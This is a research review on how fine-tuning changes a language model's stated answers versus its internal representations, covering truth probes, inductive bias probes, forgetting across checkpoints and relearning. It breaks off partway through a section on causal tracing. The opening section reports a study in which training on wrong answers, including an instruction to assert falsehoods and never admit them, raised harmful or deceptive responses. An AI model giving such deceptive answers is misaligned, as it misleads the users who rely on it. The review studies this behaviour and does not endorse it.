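Training can change a model's answers without replacing its beliefs, and this may have effects well beyond the claim it was trained on. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but otherwise harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then asked it unrelated open-ended questions to test for misalignment, such as harmful or deceptive answers. As the mathematical answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% to over 60%.

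After training on very wrong answers, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions but gave the correct answers higher probability in multiple-choice tests. A truth probe was less accurate than before at telling the wrong answers from the right ones. A tester who used only one of these measurements could conclude that the model had changed its mind completely, partly or hardly at all, depending on which one they used.

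Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then turned to single facts. From 20 recent news events, they chose the 12 for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained a separate copy to assert the false outcome of each. After training, they used a truth probe to calculate

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 2, the false ones 0.5 and s is 1.5, the margin is 1. A positive margin means that the true outcome still scores higher inside the model. All 12 copies asserted the false outcome in their answers, so the answers alone couldn't distinguish them.

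The copies with larger margins gave more misaligned responses. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, though the 0.96 apparently excludes a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. Both correlations are uncertain because there were only 12 facts. For the 0.77 correlation, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.93. The facts also differed in other ways that might affect misalignment.

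A second experiment removes some of those differences by teaching the same false fact in two ways. For one dataset, the researchers told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome had happened and told the model that it knew this to be true. They then trained the copies on the resulting answers, without these instructions. On 11 of the 12 facts, the second dataset produced less misalignment than the first. It also usually left the margin below zero, meaning that the false outcome now scored higher than the true one.

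The margin doesn't fully explain the misalignment, which rose more slowly with the margin in copies trained on the coherent story. Still, the internal reading revealed something about the effects of training that the model's answers on the topic did not. The result is also a reason to care how deep an ordinary correction goes. A true update that contradicts what the model has learned looks much like a false fact to the model, so training that changes only its answers might do harm elsewhere.

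### Judging the change against an ideal reasoner

A deep and lasting change to a belief can still be the wrong size or have the wrong effects on other beliefs. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that editing a model is a form of belief revision, so it needs a standard for what else should change along with the target. They built a partly artificial dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian agent would believe after each edit and measure how far a language model's beliefs fell short of that ideal.

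The cake example shows how such a comparison works. Suppose an agent has credence 0.05 that cakes bake at 450°F, and otherwise thinks they bake at 350°F. She thinks a bakery's ovens have a 0.8 chance of wearing out within ten years if the temperature is 450°F and a 0.3 chance if it is 350°F. Her credence in early wear is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325.

If she then learns something that raises her credence in 450°F to 0.95, without affecting how she thinks heat wears out ovens, her credence in early wear should rise to

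0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775.

If a trained model accepts 450°F but still gives early wear a probability of 0.33, it hasn't connected the new fact to its other beliefs, and if it gives 0.99, it has overreacted. The tests in *Believe It or Not* would catch the first error but could miss the second, because the judge decided only which version of the facts a response matched.

For real claims, nobody knows the right conditional probabilities. A tester could prompt the original model for the probability of early wear at each temperature, then use those estimates to calculate the probabilities the fine-tuned copy should give. This would test whether the change was consistent with the original model's estimates, but not whether the model should have accepted 450°F.

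The evidence from SDF on that question is discouraging. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In one version, they also identified the false parts. An ideal reasoner who trusted the warning would learn nothing about cakes from such a document. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

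The result was different when the researchers trained a copy of the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the false fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the copy no longer answered as though it believed the fact. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

If a copy trained on the 450°F claim passes every test of belief depth, the tester has shown that this training can change this belief, which is especially useful to know when some other beliefs resist the same training. To learn whether the model weighs evidence during training, the tester would have to train two copies on the same claim, one on good evidence and one on bad, and compare them. The experiment with the warnings comes close to this, and its two copies ended up believing much the same thing about the plausible facts.

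## Training on small new tasks to see what the model generalizes from

Fine-tuning a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F tests one belief. But whenever a model learns something new, it also has to assume which other cases are alike, and this affects how far a correction spreads. To test these assumptions, a tester can invent a property called "marl", train a model on examples where several cakes baked at 350°F have marl and several baked at 325°F don't, and then ask about other cakes. If the model groups cakes by oven temperature, it will say that other 350°F cakes have marl too, while if it groups them by name, it may say that all chocolate cakes do. Because the property is new, the model can't be repeating something it already knew.

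A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to extend a few examples to new cases. Every learner needs one, because any small set of examples fits many rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's inductive bias matches a theory of how some domain works. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it fine-tunes whole copies of the model instead of training a classifier on activations.

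### Random labels and two scores

The theory has to assign every input to a state. In a board game, for example, the input might be a list of moves and the state the resulting board, which players can often reach by several different lists of moves. The tester then does the following:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that inputs in the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on a small sample of labelled inputs.
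3. Record the copy's predictions for inputs outside the sample.
4. Repeat with new random labels and another fresh copy.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each and compared pairs of inputs drawn from 2,000 others. They don't measure accuracy, since nothing in a sample determines the label of a state that doesn't appear in it. They measure whether the predictions follow the states, with two scores:

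agreement within states = P(f(x) = f(x′) | same state)

disagreement across states = 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′) | different states)

Here f(x) is a copy's prediction for input x, and the probabilities are averages over copies and pairs of inputs. (The paper calls the scores R-IB and D-IB, for respecting and distinguishing state.)

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are in state A, inputs 3 and 4 are in state B, and the tester has fine-tuned two copies.

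| Copy | Predictions for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Two | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 6 of 8 = 0.75 |

A tester needs both scores, because a copy that predicts 1 for everything gets a perfect 1 for agreement but 0 for disagreement. A copy that guesses at random for each input averages 0.5 on both. With random labels, two states share a label half the time, so even a copy that followed the states perfectly would average only 0.5 for disagreement, the same as random guessing. (In the example, A and B happened to get different labels both times.) Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.75 here.

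### Planets and forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and star. These vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the 0s and 1s with random linear functions of the state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer and compared them with an oracle, a simple learner that gets the true state as its input. If the transformer generalized from Newton's state, its predictions for two inputs should have been similar whenever the oracle's were.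 The match was poor, and the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the transformer predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with about 9,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the transformer's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's, and three didn't include distance at all. An oracle that estimated each force from the two most similar known states led to Newton's law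 all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. The predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's law, but they may not have followed any other law either. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were different sets of points from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the numbers follow no law. One of the formulas, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), is practically constant if m₁ is in the simulation's units, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

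A tester can also put the small task in the prompt. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the strength at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

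### Lattices and Othello

The lattice experiment uses a much simpler world than Othello. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares it to listening to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. The state is the frog's position. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own, and the state is the whole board.

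Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each world. The predicted move was always legal on a lattice with five positions, and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. For the Othello test, they used ten-move openings with the same moves in different orders, so a network couldn't pass just by noticing that two games had the same moves.

The table shows the rescaled scores for three of the networks. The LSTM and the RNN are older designs that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. The untrained versions started from random weights and learned only the small tasks.

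| Network | Lattice agreement | Lattice disagreement | Othello agreement | Othello disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| RNN, untrained | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
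| RNN, trained on moves | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |

On the lattice, training on moves improved both scores for the LSTM and the RNN, and the networks did better still when there were only two or three positions. In Othello, training on moves left the transformer's agreement score unchanged and lowered its disagreement score. The disagreement score means little by itself, since the untrained RNN scored 0.990 on it with very low agreement, much like random guessing.

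The networks may instead have been generalizing from which moves were legal. The trained transformer's disagreement score was 0.458 for pairs of different Othello boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.625 for pairs that allowed different ones. All five networks showed such a gap in both worlds. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the correct ones. This fits the idea that networks trained to predict moves mainly learn the distinctions that matter for the next move. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that generalized from overall resemblance might show the same gap.

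### A board that can be read but not built on

The Othello result is surprising because earlier researchers had decoded the board state from the internal states of similar models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves. Using non-linear probes, they could tell from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The error rate with linear probes never fell below 20%.

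Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes work if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. They chose these labels because the model predicts moves for black and white in turn. At the best layer, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 35% in a network with random weights. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board, based on training seven models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

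Othello-GPT also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations along the probe's directions to change the colour of a disc, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the shift.

A model can represent the board and use it to predict moves, but not generalize from it on a new task. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in state A and −1 in state B, and the second is 3 if the last move was on the left and −3 if it was on the right. A linear probe trained on many varied examples will use the first number and read the state perfectly. The tester then fine-tunes a new output, whose weights start at zero, on one example from state A with the last move on the left. The activation is (1, 3) and the label is positive, so a gradient step moves the weights to a multiple of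 (1, 3).

| New input | Activation | Output (times a constant) |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, different last move | (1, −3) | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Different state, same last move | (−1, 3) | −1 + 9 = 8 |

The output follows the last move, even though the state can be read, because the larger number dominates the dot product in the earlier gradient formula. With enough varied examples, fine-tuning would teach the model to rely on the first number, as the probe did. In the Othello studies, Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training their probes, which typically needed about 100,000, whereas each copy in the inductive bias test got 100 examples. The studies also used different transformers, so a tester comparing the methods should run both on the same one.

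Random labels may also make the test too strict. A learner that represented all 64 squares correctly might still assume that boards differing by one disc usually have the same label. It would then get a perfect agreement score but a lower disagreement score. That assumption is sensible for most real questions about a board, such as who has more discs. A low agreement score is therefore better evidence than a low disagreement score that a model isn't generalizing from the board.

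Vafa and colleagues did try more natural tasks. When they trained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it hadn't. It had clearly learned something useful from predicting moves, though its scores on the random labels had shown no such benefit.

They report that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on the natural tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but they don't say whether the correlations are positive or negative. They combined the two scores by dividing agreement by one minus disagreement. In their published tables, this ratio has a correlation of 0.97 with the loss on one task (whether black has more discs along the edges) across all ten networks, trained and untrained. A higher loss is worse, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse on this task, the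 opposite of what they report. Much of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has an enormous ratio, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.4. The tables therefore give no reason to expect the combined score to predict how well a model will learn a new task.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Fine-tuning might also damage the knowledge that the test is meant to detect. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, after repeating the orbit experiment. They predicted the force from a trained transformer in several ways.

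| What they trained | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A linear readout of unchanged activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| The last layer of the model | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| All the weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

A linear readout of the planets' positions alone reached only 0.45, so the transformer must have computed something useful about force. After full fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked mass as closely as before, but tracked speed and distance less closely. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

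They also found the opposite error in a model trained on simulated supernovas. The model predicted the supernovas poorly, and a linear readout of its activations could barely recover their energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the model the task. Comparing the model with an untrained network, as Vafa and colleagues did for lattices and Othello, helps to catch this error.

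The replication has its own problems. Its learning rate was 0.001, which is five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose for predicting force vectors and higher than any they tried. That alone could explain much of the damage. The linear readout also seems to have been trained on more varied data than the fine-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The best formula found from the readout was 0.1/r² plus an extra sine term, which differs noticeably from Newton's law.

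Even if the objection is right, how much it matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The readout is the better way to find out whether a model represents force, since failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the information was never there. But a tester who wants to know how the model will learn from ordinary fine-tuning can't dismiss the damage as an artefact, because a real correction might cause it too. It would help to repeat the test with gentler training and check whether the state is still readable afterwards.

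### Sample size, coordinates and context

The scores also depend on how much the copies learn. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Othello test using different numbers of examples and got these results for the trained transformer.

| Examples per copy | Agreement within states | Disagreement across states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

With ten examples, the copies gave much the same answer for every board. With more examples, they distinguished different boards better but were less consistent about the same board. The transformer had the highest agreement of the five networks at ten examples but only the third highest at 500. The number of training steps mattered too, especially for the RNN, whose agreement fell from 0.759 after 10 steps to 0.550 after 500. A pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without the settings, and a ranking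 of models should hold across several settings.

The way the model receives its data may matter as well. In the orbit experiment, each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the transformer started with no information about which tokens stood for nearby positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear readout of the released model's token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The paper argues that a model with such a poor map of positions can't compute distances, and so can't compute forces. This inference seems hasty, because the model predicted positions very accurately, and its later layers may have corrected the map.

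Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that continuous coordinates worked better at every amount of data they tried, as long as they added noise to the inputs during training.

Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. When it could use only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the R² for force was only about 0.9, but the probe recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The transformer with the longer history also predicted more accurately. It seems to have learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which is correct but doesn't involve forces. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and tested their models only with probes, so they haven't shown that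 the transformer with the short history would use force when learning a small new task.

A model might therefore fail a test based on Newton's state because it generalizes from another correct description. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a theory someone has already proposed. A tester can at least score the same copies against several theories, as Vafa and colleagues did with boards and legal moves. For the invented property marl, the tester would check whether the model's answers follow oven temperature, ingredients or just the names of the cakes.

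## Tracking answers and representations across checkpoints

When a model is trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F, its answers might shift within a few dozen training steps, and its activations much later or not at all. The tester therefore saves the weights at checkpoints throughout training and runs the same tests on each one, because comparing the model only before and after training can't show when each change happened.

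### What to measure, and how often

For the cake belief, the tester needs four kinds of measurement at every checkpoint:

- Answers: what the model writes about baking temperatures, in response to wordings that the training documents didn't use.
- Representation: how a probe scores the 350°F and 450°F claims, using both the original probe and one refitted at each checkpoint.
- Use in context: whether the model still understands text that takes the old claim for granted. It could read a recipe that sets the oven to 350°F, for instance, and predict how the recipe continues.
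- Unrelated controls: answers on other subjects, and perplexity on ordinary text.

The controls can keep researchers from mistaking a broken model for a successful intervention. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) compared models that had learned some invented facts with models that hadn't, and looked for further training that would make them answer alike. One aggressive method nearly succeeded, but only because both models had stopped working, with perplexity raised to about 1,900.

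The tester also needs to know how much the measurements vary by chance. Zhou had planned to count two models as equivalent if a certain distance between their answer probabilities fell below 0.03. But models that differed only in their random seed were at least 0.040 apart on average. It's better to train a few copies with different seeds before deciding how large a difference to ignore.

Checkpoints should be close together early in training and further apart later. Some training runs in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, by Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), lasted ten million steps. Saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps would produce 1,000 of them and still miss anything that happened in the first few thousand steps. Saving one every 10 steps would produce a million. Luo and colleagues used a logarithmic grid of about 280 checkpoints, each about 6% later than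 the one before, which gives 40 checkpoints for every tenfold increase in steps.

Logarithmically spaced checkpoints are far apart late in training, and even a short gap can hide a dip in a measurement. With widely spaced checkpoints, Zhou's two groups of models seemed most alike at step 250, when the models that had learned a fact typically gave it 3 to 4.5 times the odds that the others did. More closely spaced checkpoints showed that the groups were most alike between steps 75 and 125, when the ratio was only about 1.5, and then moved apart again. A tester should therefore add checkpoints wherever a measurement seems to be changing quickly or reversing.

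### A language with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues used an artificial language so that they would know exactly what a model had to learn. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A program replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols, and repeats this for four rounds to produce 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each can become any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the original symbol.

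They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The fine-tuning data omits the rules for the other three pairs, called the deleted rules, but doesn't contradict them. The experiment is therefore closer to leaving 350°F out of a model's later training data than to training the model on statements that 350°F is wrong.

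Luo and colleagues measured generation by having the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and counting how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so about half the time.

To measure representation, they took a sequence x written with the kept rules and made a copy x′ in which a deleted synonym replaced one pair. They then calculated the similarity

q = (1/d) E[h(x)·h(x′)].

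Here h is the list of d = 512 activations at the second-to-last token, and E is the average over sequences. Each activation is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the original sequences. If the swap doesn't change the activations, q is 1. In a comparison test, swapping in pairs that stood for a different symbol gave a lower q. A q near 1 therefore means that the model still treats the deleted pair as another way of writing the same symbol.

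They also measured how well the model predicted the last token in three families of test sequences:

- Kept rules throughout, as in the fine-tuning data.
- Deleted rules throughout, so that the correct ending is one the model has learned to avoid.
- Deleted rules in the context but kept rules for everything that leads directly to the last token. The model has to understand the deleted rules to predict an ending that is still allowed.

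### Fast suppression and slow loss

The model soon stopped writing the deleted rules, but its representations of them lasted for orders of magnitude more steps.

| Stage of fine-tuning | Writes deleted rules | Similarity q | Predicts well from deleted rules in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About half the time | Near 1 | Yes |
| After suppression | Almost never | Near 1 | Yes |
| Much later | Almost never | Falling towards the value for different symbols | Increasingly poorly |

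A tester who looked only at the answers couldn't distinguish the last two stages, and might conclude after suppression that the model had lost the deleted rules. Looking only at q would hide the difference between the first two stages, and might lead the tester to conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Luo and colleagues also gave the model the first half of a sequence that used deleted rules and had it write the rest. After suppression, the model usually wrote a second half that fitted the first but used only kept rules. So it could still read the deleted rules, but seeing them didn't prompt it to write them. At much later checkpoints, the second half often didn't fit the first.

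The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, η. The optimizer in this experiment, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η at every step. If the steps all go in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

t = D/η in a consistent direction, and t = (D/η)² at random.

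Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to representational loss. Luo and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. If suppression takes 1,000 steps and representational loss takes a million, then at half the learning rate they would take 2,000 and four million. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the answers have changed but the old representations remain, and a number of steps means little unless the tester also reports the learning rate.

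### Forgetting French

To try this with real text, Luo and colleagues trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

To measure representations, they compared the model's activations for a sentence with its activations for the same words in shuffled order. The two should differ if the model understands the sentence. For French, the two sets of activations became much more similar only after about step 100. Until then, a French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage hardly helped.

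Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did a model trained on English and Turkish. But the gap between the two changes was much narrower than in the artificial language, and each fine-tuning run used only one seed. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models to use a single code formatting style, they saw the separation only in some cases.

Answers can also come back without retraining on the old material. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes settings in which learning new facts initially shifts the model's activations in a shared direction, which obscures old facts. The shift fades once the model has learned the new facts, and the old ones return. If the shift keeps helping with the new facts, it stays and the old ones remain hidden. The paper uses a deliberately extreme basic model and tests only one pretrained model, so it's unclear how common such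 recoveries are. But they are another reason not to conclude from a single checkpoint that a belief is lost.

### When the answers catch up with the representation

Training can also teach a model to use information that it already represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied post-training, which turns a base model (one fresh from pre-training) into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. For three of the six model families in the study, developers had released checkpoints from each stage.

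Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The 748 pairs of true and false statements came from Marks and Tegmark. He compared the answers with a probe that he refitted for each checkpoint, and scored both by their sensitivity,

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 is chance, a negative score means that false statements tend to rank above true ones, and 4.54 is the highest score possible with 748 pairs.

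| Model | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

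The probe separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the models' answers often didn't. A score of 0.80 means that the OLMo 2 base model ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time. The Apertus base model did so only 27% of the time. Both models tended to answer "False", but that doesn't fully explain these results, because the score depends on how strongly a model prefers "True" for one statement compared with another. Supervised fine-tuning largely or completely corrected both models' answers. The Gemma results are less certain, because those base models gave the words "True" and "False" only 18% and 25% of their probability.

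A probe already at its maximum can't show an improvement, so this result doesn't establish that post-training left the representation alone and changed only how the models used it. Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models it ranked them the wrong way round, scoring −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, as though it detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05, so something about the representation had changed.

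Patching activations between checkpoints supports this for OLMo 2. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model, which produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, the same kind of patch produced at most 23% at any layer. Most of the improvement in Apertus came from activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

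### Training back on the original claim

If a model has stopped saying 350°F, the tester can train it on the 350°F claim again and count the steps until the old answer returns. If some of the old belief remains, the model should relearn it faster than a model that never held it. Both models need the same training statements, the same learning rate and their optimizers reset before training.

Luo and colleagues ran this test by training their bilingual model on English alone, then retraining it on both languages. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model regained its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. The English-only model is a better comparison than a model with random weights, because training on English makes French easier to learn.

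The test in the artificial language shows that a model may be slow to return to an old answer even though it still represents it. The time needed to relearn the deleted rules began to rise while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had continued to make those rules less probable, and retraining had to undo this. For the lowest level of the grammar, relearning always took longer than learning from random weights. The test used a single seed.

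For a common belief such as 350°F, there is no comparable model that never held it. Zhou avoided this problem by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", with one of three histories for each fact:

- Learned: the model trained on the fact.
- Control: it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often, but never together.
- Wrong: it learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

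Zhou then trained all the models on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the originals. At step 100, Zhou taught each model the correct facts using two new sentences per fact and tested it with other wordings. The score was the log-odds of the right answer among eight options, and Zhou averaged the gain in this score after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. This spacing weights the first few updates, when most of the learning happens, as much as the later ones.

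Across 192 facts, the models that had once learned a fact gained 0.177 more in log-odds than the controls, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The advantage appeared with all three seeds. Models that had learned the wrong answer gained no more than the controls, so mere practice with the question probably doesn't explain the advantage. A model needed about four updates to give a new fact a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 fewer (18%) if it had once learned the fact.

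The models that had learned a fact also started slightly ahead. Zhou measured gains from each model's own starting point, and the advantage in relearning remained after further adjustments for this difference. Between steps 50 and 250, that advantage stayed roughly constant while the answers got worse and then partly recovered. Measuring how much the answers had worsened would therefore not have shown how easily the model could relearn the facts. The effect is small and comes from one small model that forgot the facts while learning unrelated ones. To find out whether a correction has replaced a belief, a tester would need to repeat the experiment with training that contradicts the original fact.

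Internal readings may help identify models that will relearn quickly. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The more accessible the knowledge remained in a model's activations, the fewer steps the model needed to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. But the measure didn't predict which individual facts would return, so testing a particular belief still requires retraining the model on it.

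### From order to cause

A series of checkpoints shows which change came first and how fast each one happened, but not what caused them. In the artificial language, the model stopped writing the deleted rules long before it lost their representations. Continuing pressure against those rules may have gradually removed the representations, or the weights may have just drifted.

Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the training loss to ignore any wrong token to which the model already assigned very low probability. This removed most of the continuing pressure, and the model's use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of falling further. Yet the representations disappeared on the same schedule as before, which suggests that drift was the cause.

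In another set of runs, they pulled the weights back slightly towards their original values at every step. Suppression happened at the usual time, but with a strong enough pull the representations lasted for the whole run. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights towards zero, instead destroyed the representations when it was strong enough to matter. This took roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that would be 100,000 steps.

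Researchers can also test for causes by swapping parts of models. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. A model that went from German to French soon did almost no better on German than if it had ignored the audio. But traces of the first language remained in the earliest layers, and the models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it. To test whether these traces caused the faster relearning, Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without the early exposure, which removed a significant part of the advantage.

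The released checkpoints in Laubrock's study likewise show when post-training changed a model's answers, but not which training data caused the change. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 2 worse at another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its sensitivity on newspaper articles fell from −0.14 to −0.54. To investigate the data's role, Laubrock fine-tuned several copies of the base model on the same 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts, labeled correctly for some copies and randomly for others.

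| Texts | Sensitivity after correct labels | Sensitivity after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Since only the labels differed, they must have caused the differences between the copies. Correct labels made the answers worse on chat messages because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. Copies trained on the conversations alone didn't show the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. But the official fine-tuning used about 47 times as many conversations and updated all the weights, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

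## Predicting from the untouched model how training will change it

Checkpoints show how a belief changes during training, but someone has to pay for the training first. If testers could predict the result from the untouched model, they would know which corrections to attempt and which side effects to look for.

To test such a forecast fairly, the tester takes the reading, then trains the model, then scores the forecast on claims that played no part in building it. Otherwise it's easy to find a predictor that only seems to work. For example, taking five kinds of reading at each of 30 layers gives 150 candidate predictors. Even if all of them were independent noise, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the results for 20 claims, but it would not predict the results for 20 new ones.

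Researchers have tried predictors that use increasing amounts of information about the model: where it stores a fact, what probability it gives to a word, what a probe can read from it, how its outputs would respond to small weight changes, and how it behaves in the first few steps of training.

### Where the model stores a fact

It seems natural that a fact should be easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

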